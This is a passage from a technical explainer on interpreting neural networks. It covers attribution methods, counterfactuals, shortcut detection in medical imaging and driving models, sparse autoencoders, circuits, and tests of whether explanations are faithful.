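The arithmetic in all of these rows is correct. In their survey of the mathematics, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of this kind depends on such choices and that authors should publish them with the scores. They add that two methods may disagree because they use different comparisons, in which case the disagreement reveals little about the model.

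Real features also tend to occur together, which makes it unclear what removing one means. A method can fill the gap with values from other patients, but this may create impossible patients, such as one whose upper blood pressure reading is below the lower one. Alternatively, it can average only over patients who share the remaining features. The combinations are then realistic, but fever could still get a positive score even if the model ignores it, because feverish patients are more likely to have high lactate. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute among researchers over which approach is better. The first seems preferable for debugging, since a developer wants to know what the model uses.

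### Gradients and heat maps

Removing parts of an image one by one takes many runs of a network, but computing the gradient takes only about one extra pass. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly, written ∂f/∂xᵢ. Training uses the same calculus, but to find how the loss depends on each weight rather than how the output depends on each pixel. The earliest saliency maps showed the size of the gradient at every pixel.

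To apply it to the sepsis model, let fever F and lactate L vary smoothly from 0 to 1, with

risk = 0.10 + 0.10F + 0.20L + 0.40FL

This formula reproduces all four risks in the table. The gradient for fever is 0.10 + 0.40L. For the patient with both signs, the gradient is 0.50 for fever and 0.60 for lactate. These values match the occlusion scores, so together they also include the shared effect twice.

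Gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so x gets no credit even though the output depends only on x.

Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

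IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For an image, the baseline might be entirely black. The computer blends from black to the real image in small steps and calculates the gradient for each pixel at every step. It then averages each pixel's gradients and multiplies the average by how much that pixel changed. In the sepsis example, F and L both equal α along the line. The gradient for fever rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and averages 0.30, while the gradient for lactate rises from 0.20 to 0.60 and averages 0.40. These averages happen to equal the Shapley values.

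The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The proof is short. Let g(α) be the output at a point α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of f(x) − f(x′), and they advise developers to check that it is close.

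Completeness means that every smooth path from the baseline to the input gives the same total credit, but different paths can divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, though other reasonable rules remain. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit because it is always the smaller one along the line, while the Shapley method gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

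With the black baseline, a pixel that is already black does not change along the line, so its score is zero whatever the network does with it. This is a drawback for X-rays, where healthy lungs look dark because they are full of air, and that darkness may be good evidence against pneumonia.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) takes its gradients inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer produces a set of small grids, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. If Aᵏ is the k-th grid and f_c is the score for a class c such as pneumonia, the method calculates

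αₖ = average over positions of ∂f_c/∂Aᵏ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The first line gives each pattern a weight that measures how much the class score depends on it. The second adds up the grids using those weights and discards negative totals, so the map shows only evidence for the class. Software then enlarges the map to fit the image.

In CheXNet, for example, the last layer has 1,024 grids of 7 by 7 positions. The network averages each grid to get the 1,024 activations that go into its final weighted sum, so each αₖ is one of the weights in that sum divided by 49. Each position in the map corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so such heat maps look like soft blobs. A blob over the left lung may not show whether a faint shadow or a wire caused it.

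### The smallest change that would alter the output

To find a counterfactual explanation like the one for the loan applicant, a program searches for the input x* closest to x that puts the output on the other side of a threshold t:

minimise distance(x, x*) subject to f(x*) < t

If the sepsis model raises an alert at a score of 0.50, removing either sign would prevent it. The score would be 0.30 without the fever and 0.20 without the high lactate, so the patient has two equally small counterfactuals. If the threshold is 0.25, only the change in lactate is enough. A counterfactual explanation needs no baseline, but it does need a threshold and a measure of distance. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether ten years of age is a bigger change than one degree of temperature.

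The person affected can sometimes act on the answer, but the smallest change that would alter the prediction may be impossible, such as becoming younger, or may not help. For example, paracetamol could lower the patient's temperature and turn off the alert without treating the infection.

For images, the search for a counterfactual often produces a useless result, because tiny changes to many pixels can completely alter a network's output while remaining invisible to a person. Developers who want an informative counterfactual therefore use a second network to keep the altered image realistic. *RoentMod* (2025) describes such a tool, which modifies chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts in the models that analyze them.

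### Shortcuts in medical images

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. In the first year of the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks and investigated what they had learned. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to the team's computer science school (Allen School, 2021).

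The main network had the same design as CheXNet. Its training data had the same weakness as the earlier work, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, even in how staff labelled the images, would predict the diagnosis perfectly. The network did well on new images from these sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain.

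To find the cause of this drop, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, with the COVID-negative training images as the baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, arrows that authors had drawn, and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

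To test these clues directly, the team then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The score z, the number that goes into the sigmoid, fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. That rise is enough to turn a probability of 0.001 into 0.999. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the score by 6.57. Both effects were much larger than chance would explain.

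DeGrave and colleagues also made counterfactuals by training networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and positive ones as negative. The lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but side markers often appeared or disappeared too. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed to match the redrawn images. A network could therefore use genuine signs of disease as well as easier clues.

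Tests did not support other explanations for the poor results in Spain. Simpler models did just as badly, and so did models trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others. Some shortcuts may even work in a new hospital. For instance, a network can recognise a patient's sex in any hospital, and this will improve its results in both the original hospital and the new one if more men than women are infected in both. A good score on outside data therefore does not prove that a network uses signs of disease.

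Most of the evidence in this study came from the swaps, which tested a suspicion that the maps had raised. The team ran its experiments on networks it had built to resemble published ones, so the results don't measure how much any particular published model relied on side markers.

Researchers have also used attribution to find faults in networks outside hospitals. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms in one molecule had identical attribution scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the team to discover that the network's design failed to combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. Attribution also showed that a network for classifying questions treated the word "charles" as a sign that the answer should be yes or no.

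More recent work tries to avoid having a person inspect maps one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares attribution maps to locate shortcuts. It lists known shortcuts, including chest drains, MRI scanner brand, and ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. Its team had earlier compared maps for Alzheimer's disease with maps for sex and race, and found that classifiers used demographic clues that no person could see in brain scans. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026) sorts maps into groups so that an auditor can look for several shortcuts at once. It covers chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin lesions.

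The same methods now extend to models that produce text. Dehghani's master's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2025), adapts LIME to language models by altering the words of a prompt, measuring how much the answers change, and fitting a weighted sum to the changes. For models that produce text about chest X-rays, *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) examines whether the maps are faithful to the model.

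### What steering networks responded to

PilotNet, a research system from NVIDIA, learned to steer from video of human drivers. The 2017 version had nine layers and converted a camera image directly into a steering command. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers …*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts of the image that influenced the command. They averaged the activations in each convolutional layer, enlarged the deepest layer's average to the size of the layer before it, and multiplied the two. They repeated this layer by layer back to the input image. A region stayed bright only if it was active in every convolutional layer.

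The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of other cars. On a road without markings they highlighted parked cars, and elsewhere they highlighted roadside grass. They did not highlight a line from a pedestrian crossing, which runs across the road and doesn't help with steering. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, though the team believed the training data included no vehicles of that kind.

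A highly activated region may not affect the steering, because later layers may not use that activation, so Bojarski and colleagues ran a test on 200 images. When they shifted only the highlighted regions sideways, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting everything else had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the steering depended on the highlighted areas, but it is less precise than the maps look because the team widened each region by 30 pixels before moving it.

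Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the explanation into the network. Their steering model gave each of 200 positions in the image an attention weight, which controlled how much information from that position went on to the next stage. But the positions it gave weight to did not always affect the steering. They included trees and bushes where road signs often stand, which the network then made no use of. Kim and Canny therefore grouped the attended areas into blobs, blacked out each in turn, and kept only those whose removal changed the steering. They developed the method on about 16 hours of driving, mostly on motorways in clear daylight.

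These experiments date from an early stage of end-to-end driving. By 2020 PilotNet produced a path for the car instead of a steering angle, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), and current planners combine images from several cameras. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) calculates maps for three such planners and uses them to measure how heavily a plan depends on particular evidence, overall, within one camera's view and across cameras. It proposes using these measures to warn that a plan may be wrong, which would not require anyone to look at the maps.

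*CADET* (2026) audits a trained planner for dependence on irrelevant objects, without retraining it. In tests on the SparseDrive planner, road users physically relevant to the car's path influenced the plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as irrelevant ones. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant road user changed the plan as much as a relevant one. An engineer who looked only at the average could miss these frames, which might lead to a crash.

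### Where, but not what or why

Even a faithful map doesn't identify what the network found at the location it marks. If a chest X-ray map is bright where a drain enters the chest, the network may have responded to the drain, to the collapsed lung behind it, or to both. Altering only one of them can separate their effects, as swapping the side markers did. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) similarly notes that, for steering, a heat map shows a developer which features are important but not why the model treats them as important. Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not reveal how features interact or what logic the network applies to them.

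The scores also don't identify causes in the world outside the model. Removing a feature and rerunning the model shows how the output depends on that feature, at least for the chosen replacement. But a high score for fever doesn't mean that fever caused the sepsis, since the infection may have caused the fever, the high lactate and the sepsis. Similarly, PilotNet used parked cars to steer on an unmarked road, although parked cars don't determine where the road goes. They were a reliable guide in the training videos, but wouldn't be if a car were parked across the lane.

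Before trying to remove a shortcut, a developer also needs to know which parts of the network are responsible for it. In October 2026, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* studied this problem for chest X-ray models that can learn to read a hospital's code in the corner of the image. Grad-CAM and LIME can highlight the corner, but finding the components that read the code requires tools that work inside the network.

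## Visualising and reverse-engineering what a network has learned

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal activations produce its output. Researchers try to find out what activates a unit and what effect its activation has, for example to identify the parts of a network that respond to a hospital's code.

### Generating an image for a unit

Feature visualisation searches for the image that makes a chosen unit most active:

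x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The computer starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the value in the brackets, changes every pixel slightly to raise that value, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in training.

Without the penalty, the search usually produces an image like television static, because many tiny changes to pixels can together produce a very high activation. The penalty might measure the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth shapes. Engineers can also build the image from broad and fine waves and adjust those instead of the pixels. They call such restraints regularisation. Regularisation makes the picture easier to recognise, but the result then depends on the engineer's choice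 of restraint as well as on the network.

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested whether pathologists could recognise such pictures. The team used a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on a huge number of tissue images. Smaller models use its activations as input for particular tasks. The team added a layer that sorts bowel tissue into nine types, then generated a picture for each type by raising that type's score over 8,192 steps. Four pathologists labelled the pictures and a set of real scans. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.75 for the scans and 0.31 for the pictures.

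An activation atlas stays closer to real data. The team collected the activations that real images produced, arranged similar ones next to each other on a map, and divided the map into cells. For each cell, it then generated an image that reproduced the average activations. Pathologists' agreement on these generated images was 0.58 for tissue types and 0.82 for broad groups of cancers, but only 0.11 for closely related cancers. Pathologists also tended to disagree about real images of the classes the atlas separated poorly, so some of the confusion may come from the tissue itself. None of these figures measures whether a generated image matches what the network calculates, and Gustav and colleagues warn against treating the images as reconstructions of its decision process.

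A network's makers can also manipulate the pictures. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes a "fooling circuit", which is added to a network to make its units produce arbitrary visualisations, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs stays the same. Adding the circuit requires access to the network, so it is a bigger threat to an outsider who receives pictures from a vendor than to a developer who generates them. Feature visualisation is still a useful tool, according to the paper. A developer can compare each picture with real images that activate the same unit.

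### The images that activate a unit most

To find the images that activate a unit most strongly, the developer runs a large collection through the network and sorts it by the unit's activation. If the top fifty X-rays all show chest drains, "chest drain" is a reasonable first label. But those X-rays may also have something else in common, such as a collapsed lung. Other things may also activate the unit moderately, and moderate activations are far more common than extreme ones.

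Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, found that the images that most strongly activated a learned feature were often not enough to label it, because one image of cancer tissue contains many structures and the important differences are subtle. They trained a second network to generate a tissue image from a foundation model's activations. They could then increase one feature, hold the others fixed, and ask pathologists what had changed in the image.

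One of the models studied predicts a genetic mutation in lung cancer. Its two most influential features both had top examples with "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. Turning up one feature also added tissue around the glands, while turning up the other mainly changed the cells that line them. The labels became more precise, but the image generator may have introduced errors, since it could add a structure just because it usually accompanied the feature in the training images.

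### Probes and concept vectors

A developer who already has a concept in mind can test for it directly. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network. It is usually a weighted sum followed by the sigmoid function:

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations in one layer and w is the probe's list of weights. To look for chest drains, the developer runs X-rays with and without drains through the network and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart using only the activations. If the probe succeeds on new X-rays, the layer contains information about drains.

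The network may not use the information that a probe detects. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations a₁ and a₂, and a drain in the image adds 0.6 to a₁ and 0.8 to a₂. A probe could easily detect this change. But if the rest of the network uses only the value of 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂, the drain changes that value by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

Concept activation vectors partly address this. The probe's weights define a direction v, along which the activations move when the concept is present. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method from 2017, calculates how quickly the score for a class changes in that direction:

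S(x) = ∇f_c(a(x)) · v

TCAV then reports the share of images in the class for which S is positive. In the example, the gradient is (0.8, −0.6) and v is (0.6, 0.8), so S is zero and TCAV correctly finds no sensitivity to drains. But if the X-rays with drains also tended to show collapsed lungs, v may represent a mixture of drains and collapsed lungs. Like any method based on a single gradient, TCAV can also miss an effect where the output has levelled off.

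Probes can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used probes to check whether the internal features of a driving planner carried the car's speed, acceleration and instructed direction. Successive moments of one drive look so similar that a probe can do well by memorising the drive. They therefore tested only on drives excluded from the probes' training data. They also penalised features that a classifier could use to identify the individual scenario.

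### Removing and swapping activations

To find out whether the network uses a unit, the developer has to interfere with it. Ablation replaces the unit's activation with zero or with its average, and runs the rest of the network again:

effect = f(a) − f(a with aᵢ replaced)

This is occlusion applied inside the network. Activation patching instead compares two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same X-ray with and without the hospital's code. Suppose the network's score is 2.0 with the code and −1.0 without it. The developer runs the network on the X-ray without the code, but replaces one unit's activation with its value from the other run. If the score rises to 0.5, that unit restores 1.5 of the 3.0 difference, or half.

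These experiments can show that an output depends on a unit, which a probe can't. But like occlusion, they can miss a unit if another unit carries the same information, and an unusual replacement value can disrupt the network for unrelated reasons. A careful experiment therefore also removes randomly chosen units with similar activity for comparison.

Like attribution scores, these results are about causes inside the model, not in the world. When Kim and colleagues strengthened ten features for lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, in the slides of 76 breast cancer patients, a survival model predicted a lower risk. This is evidence that the model's prediction depends on lymphocytes, but Kim and colleagues accept that only clinical trials can show whether giving patients more of these cells would help them live longer.

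### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are often the wrong thing to label because many respond to several unrelated features. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) describes the individual activations of these models as very polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more features to represent than units, so it represents each feature as a combination of units. This causes little confusion as long as only a few features occur in any one image.

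In the two-unit layer, for example, a wire might activate only the first unit, in the direction (1, 0), and the edge of a rib only the second, in (0, 1). A drain might activate both, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The images that activate the first unit would then include some of wires and some of drains.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate directions. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use the basic form:

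h = max(0, Wₑ(a − b_d) + bₑ)

â = W_d h + b_d

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ hᵢ

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activations a into a longer list of features h. The second is the decoder, which is trained to rebuild the activations from those features, and each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, so training leaves most of them at zero for any one image. Witte and colleagues used this method to turn 768 activations into 3,840 features.

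The penalty determines which features the autoencoder uses. A decoder could rebuild the activations (0.6, 0.8) exactly from 0.6 of a wire and 0.8 of a rib edge, or from 1.0 of a drain. The penalty is 1.4λ for the first combination and λ for the second, so training favours the drain. This assumes that all the directions have the same length. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by pairing tiny feature values with very long directions. The training data doesn't label the drain for the autoencoder, so a person still has to inspect the feature and name it.

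Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest features. Kim and colleagues built one, PICASSO, that turns 1,280 activations into 40,960 features and keeps 30 for each image. They trained it on more than 120 million small images of tissue from 32 types of cancer.

The features never reproduce the activations perfectly, and the lost part may matter. PICASSO's 30 features account for just over 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, but when Kim and colleagues gave the rebuilt activations to several clinical models, the predictions hardly changed. Motzkus and Bernhard's autoencoder reproduced more than 99 per cent of the variation in the activations of GTRS, a driving planner, yet inserting it lowered the planner's score on a driving benchmark from 0.524 to 0.496. A developer therefore needs to test the rebuilt activations on the model's task.

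The features also may not be the network's natural parts, since two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that no general theorem shows that the recovered features are unique or complete, and that people tend to over-interpret the labels. Researchers therefore have to defend particular labels in practice, by showing that they hold up in repeated training runs and that removing the features changes the output as expected from the labels.

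### From a biopsy to a causal test

A system for grading prostate cancer illustrates the whole process. Pathologists assign areas of tumour to Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, mainly by the shape of the glands, and higher patterns are more dangerous. In pattern 4, some glands are cribriform, meaning they look like a sieve. The system, described in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026), was designed to show which of these structures a grade was based on.

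Software first cuts the slide into tiles and runs them through a foundation model. It then takes 1,536 activations from the 18th of the model's 24 main blocks for each square of tissue about 32 micrometres wide. A sparse autoencoder, trained on 4,048 biopsy slides, turns these into 2,048 features, of which about 48 are active in a typical square.

The labels came from panels of three pathologists, who had outlined structures such as cribriform glands on small cores of prostate tissue. Zafeiriou and colleagues used 812 of these cores to train the autoencoder further, together with a predictor for each structure. Each predictor used the features to estimate what fraction of the three pathologists had marked each square, and a penalty limited how many features it could use. The predictor for cribriform glands used 24 features. Across six structures, 69 features received names and 1,979 did not.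 The named features therefore match the pathologists' categories partly because the training pushed them towards those categories.

To check the names, the team used 203 other cores and a measure called lift:

lift = (average reader vote, weighted by the feature's activation) / (plain average reader vote)

A lift of 1 means the feature is no more active on the structure than elsewhere. The measure includes weak activations, which a list of top examples leaves out, as well as strong ones. The cribriform features together had a lift of 3.2, and 20 of the 24 had a higher lift for cribriform glands than for any other structure. The labels for comedonecrosis, dead tissue inside tumour glands, were much less convincing. Only one of the five features with this label had its highest lift for comedonecrosis, because comedonecrosis often occurs alongside other pattern 5 structures and shares features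 with them.

The team then tested whether the features had a causal effect on grading. A separate grading network takes all 2,048 features as input and gives the probability of each pattern in each square. In one outlined region, setting the cribriform features to zero lowered the probability of pattern 4 by 0.61. The team repeated such removals on 100 slides and compared them with removing 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched in number and in how often they were active.

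| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in squares given this pattern | Change after random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

This is strong evidence that the grading network depends on the named features, but the contrast with the random sets may be somewhat exaggerated. The team matched the sets on how often features were active but not on how strongly, and the 69 named features made up about 42 per cent of all activity in tumour tissue. Removing them may have taken away more of the network's input than removing a random set did.

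Nearly half of the pattern 4 results remained, so the network also uses evidence that nobody has named. A concept bottleneck model could not use such evidence, because it must base its prediction on named concepts alone. Across all 506 test slides, removing the pattern 3 features also increased the number of squares labelled pattern 4 by 52 per cent. A pathologist who tried this on a slide might therefore see the grade get worse without having added any evidence of a more dangerous tumour.

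The names were mostly stable when Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the labelling stage seven times, three of them with independently trained autoencoders. For five of the six structures, the accuracy of the resulting maps varied by less than 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comedonecrosis, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. The individual features may have differed between runs, but a pathologist would have seen nearly the same map of cribriform glands each time.

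Using the sparse features reduced accuracy slightly. A single grading network with sparse features scored 0.728 for overlap with the reference labels, while an otherwise identical network with the original activations scored 0.742. On biopsies from another hospital, the network with sparse features did better on patterns 4 and 5.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

Features can also help a developer to correct a model that has learned a shortcut. Tissue sometimes folds when placed on a slide. Kim and colleagues deliberately trained a tumour classifier on images in which folds appeared with normal tissue, then tested it on images in which they appeared with tumours. The share of tumours it detected fell from 99 to 61 per cent. Setting five features that represented folds to zero raised this to 95 per cent without retraining. The team knew what to remove because it had planted the shortcut.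 A developer working with a real model would first have to suspect that it relied on folds.

The same method can test a model for shortcuts that nobody planted. Kim and colleagues used integrated gradients to score each feature's contribution to the output of a model that detects the spread of breast cancer to the lymph nodes. Removing the five highest-scoring features changed the result from "tumour" to "normal" in over 80 per cent of 1,000 images. The top two corresponded to large tumour cells and to a mixture of tumour cells and lymphocytes, which pathologists also look for.

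Differences between scanners are harder to isolate. Witte and colleagues had images of the same prostate tissue from two scanning set-ups. They trained a probe on the sparse features to tell the set-ups apart, removed the features it weighted most heavily, and trained a new model to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. On the two familiar set-ups, accuracy rose from 68.4 to 69.6, on a scale where 50 is chance. Most of this gain came from the autoencoder itself, since accuracy was already 69.3 with no features removed. On four unfamiliar kinds of image, average accuracy rose from 61.4 to 62.2, but only after the team removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features. Even then, accuracy fell on one of the four. Information about the scanner therefore seems to be spread over much of the network's representation.

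Simpler tools often do as well as sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers that use sparse features with ordinary probes on the activations of language models. The sparse features did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. In medical imaging, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that just ten sparse features preserved up to 87.8 per cent of a foundation model's performance on later tasks, which means that at least 12.2 per cent was lost.

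A probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder can find a pattern no one was looking for, such as a fold in the tissue. Once a developer has found and named the pattern, an ordinary probe may detect it more accurately and with less computation.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

A list of features does not explain how the network gets from one to the next. A circuit is a small set of features or units, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. An attribution graph maps such connections for a single input. Each node is an active feature, and each arrow has a weight for how much one feature contributes to a later one, commonly estimated as

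weight from i to j = hᵢ × ∂hⱼ/∂hᵢ

In a driving model, for example, a developer might follow the arrows back from "slow down" to "stopped car ahead" and then to "brake lights". This chain is a hypothesis, which the developer can test by removing "brake lights" and checking whether the later features weaken. The named nodes leave out whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, so the graph may miss part of the real mechanism. Researchers developed these methods mainly on language models and have since applied them to biology, as in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that some behaviours may have no compact circuit.

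Motzkus and Bernhard built a simple circuit for GTRS. This planner rates many possible paths and has a separate output for each requirement, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. They placed a sparse autoencoder with 256 features just before these outputs. Testing every feature exactly would have taken too long, so they first estimated each one's effect with a gradient:

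estimated effect = ∂f/∂hᵢ × (hᵢ − average hᵢ)

If a feature has an activation of 2.0, an average of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1, the estimate is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15. The researchers then replaced the most promising features with their averages, one at a time, measured the actual change in each output, and kept only the strongest links.

In the circuit, features for a car directly ahead affected every output, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a close car in front often means that traffic is waiting at a junction. An engineer could use this finding to design new tests, such as a red light with no other cars, or a car ahead that drives through a red light. But the circuit has only one step, from features to outputs, so it does not show how the network recognises a car ahead.

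They also found features that were active but counted against the chosen path. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active because the car could have turned left, but it lowered the score for going straight on.

Finally, they removed three features that seemed to harm several outputs. The benchmark score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. About 0.03 of this gain only made up for the damage from inserting the autoencoder, so the improvement over the original planner was about 0.07. The car kept to the road better and had fewer collisions, but made less progress along its route. Unlike Zafeiriou and colleagues, Motzkus and Bernhard do not report what happens after removing random features, so the gain may partly reflect a general shift towards caution.

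Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a planner that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. They grouped sparse features that tended to be active together, and could identify the instruction from the most active group in 98.3 per cent of scenes. The instruction was one of the planner's inputs, so this result, like a successful probe, shows only that the information is still present, not how the planner uses it.

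Their tests with edited images are more informative. They changed green traffic lights to red or added stop signs or pedestrians, and kept the planner's other inputs the same. In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to stopping and strongly affected a few features. If those features caused the stop, increasing them by hand should also make the car brake. Braking changed in the expected direction in only 61 per cent of cases, when guessing would give about 50. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so one accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. A label such as "red light" would therefore be a poor guide to how most of these features affect the car's driving.

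The tests also used recorded drives, in which a changed plan had no effect on what the camera recorded next. Researchers have begun to apply sparse features to world models, which predict how a traffic scene will develop. One example is *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026).

### Use by developers and outsiders

Developers have benefited most from findings that suggested a specific change. When Motzkus and Bernhard switched off the rear camera of iPAD, another planner, none of its sparse features changed. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. Its developers can therefore remove the camera or train the planner to use it. Gagvani and colleagues used sparse features to correct their planner's choice between 50 possible paths, which reduced its average error by 3.4 per cent. Using the original activations instead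 gave about four-fifths of this improvement.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which studies a model that writes radiology reports, also presents the method as a tool for model builders, who might turn features up or down to suppress unsafe behaviour. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features to suggest links between tissue appearance and clinical facts about the patient, which scientists can then investigate.

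None of these studies describes a patient, regulator, court or crash investigator using the results to judge a decision. Kim and colleagues suggest that regulators could audit models with PICASSO, but the pathologists in their study helped label features and did not hold anyone to account. A regulator would need access to the model, or at least the right to choose which features to remove. Otherwise, a vendor could show only the experiments that turned out well.

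The prostate system comes closest to being usable by outsiders, because its labels are terms pathologists already use. If the system assigns pattern 4 and that grade depends on its cribriform features, a pathologist can check the slide for cribriform glands. A second pathologist could do the same for a patient who disputes the diagnosis. Zafeiriou and colleagues propose giving pathologists the maps and the removal test, but have not yet studied whether pathologists grade better with them.

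## Whether an explanation is true of the model

A pathologist looking at a heat map over a slide can see that the bright area contains a tumour, but not whether the network used that area. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without being plausible, and the reverse. The maps that DeGrave and colleagues made for their COVID-19 network highlighted the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side. No radiologist would accept a letter as a sign of infection, but swapping the letters greatly changed the network's score, so the explanation was faithful. If a network relied on the letters but its map highlighted a cloudy patch of lung, a radiologist would probably find the map convincing, although it would be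 false. Such a map is worse for a developer than no map, because it makes a shortcut look like sound medical reasoning.

Plausible maps raise people's trust. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* describes experts reviewing Grad-CAM maps for a network that identifies blood cells. The highlighted regions closely matched the experts' own in 74.7 per cent of cases, and in 86.7 per cent of evaluations the experts said they trusted the network more after seeing the explanation. According to the paper, this agreement is a sign of plausibility and can't show that the maps reflect the network's decision process.

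### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If they are replaced with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, so a faithful saliency map should change completely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomising the weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the input, and comparing the maps before and after.

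Randomising the weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The map for a photograph of a bird therefore looked almost the same whether or not the network could recognise birds. With integrated gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost immediately. The outline remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which carries features of the picture itself into the map.

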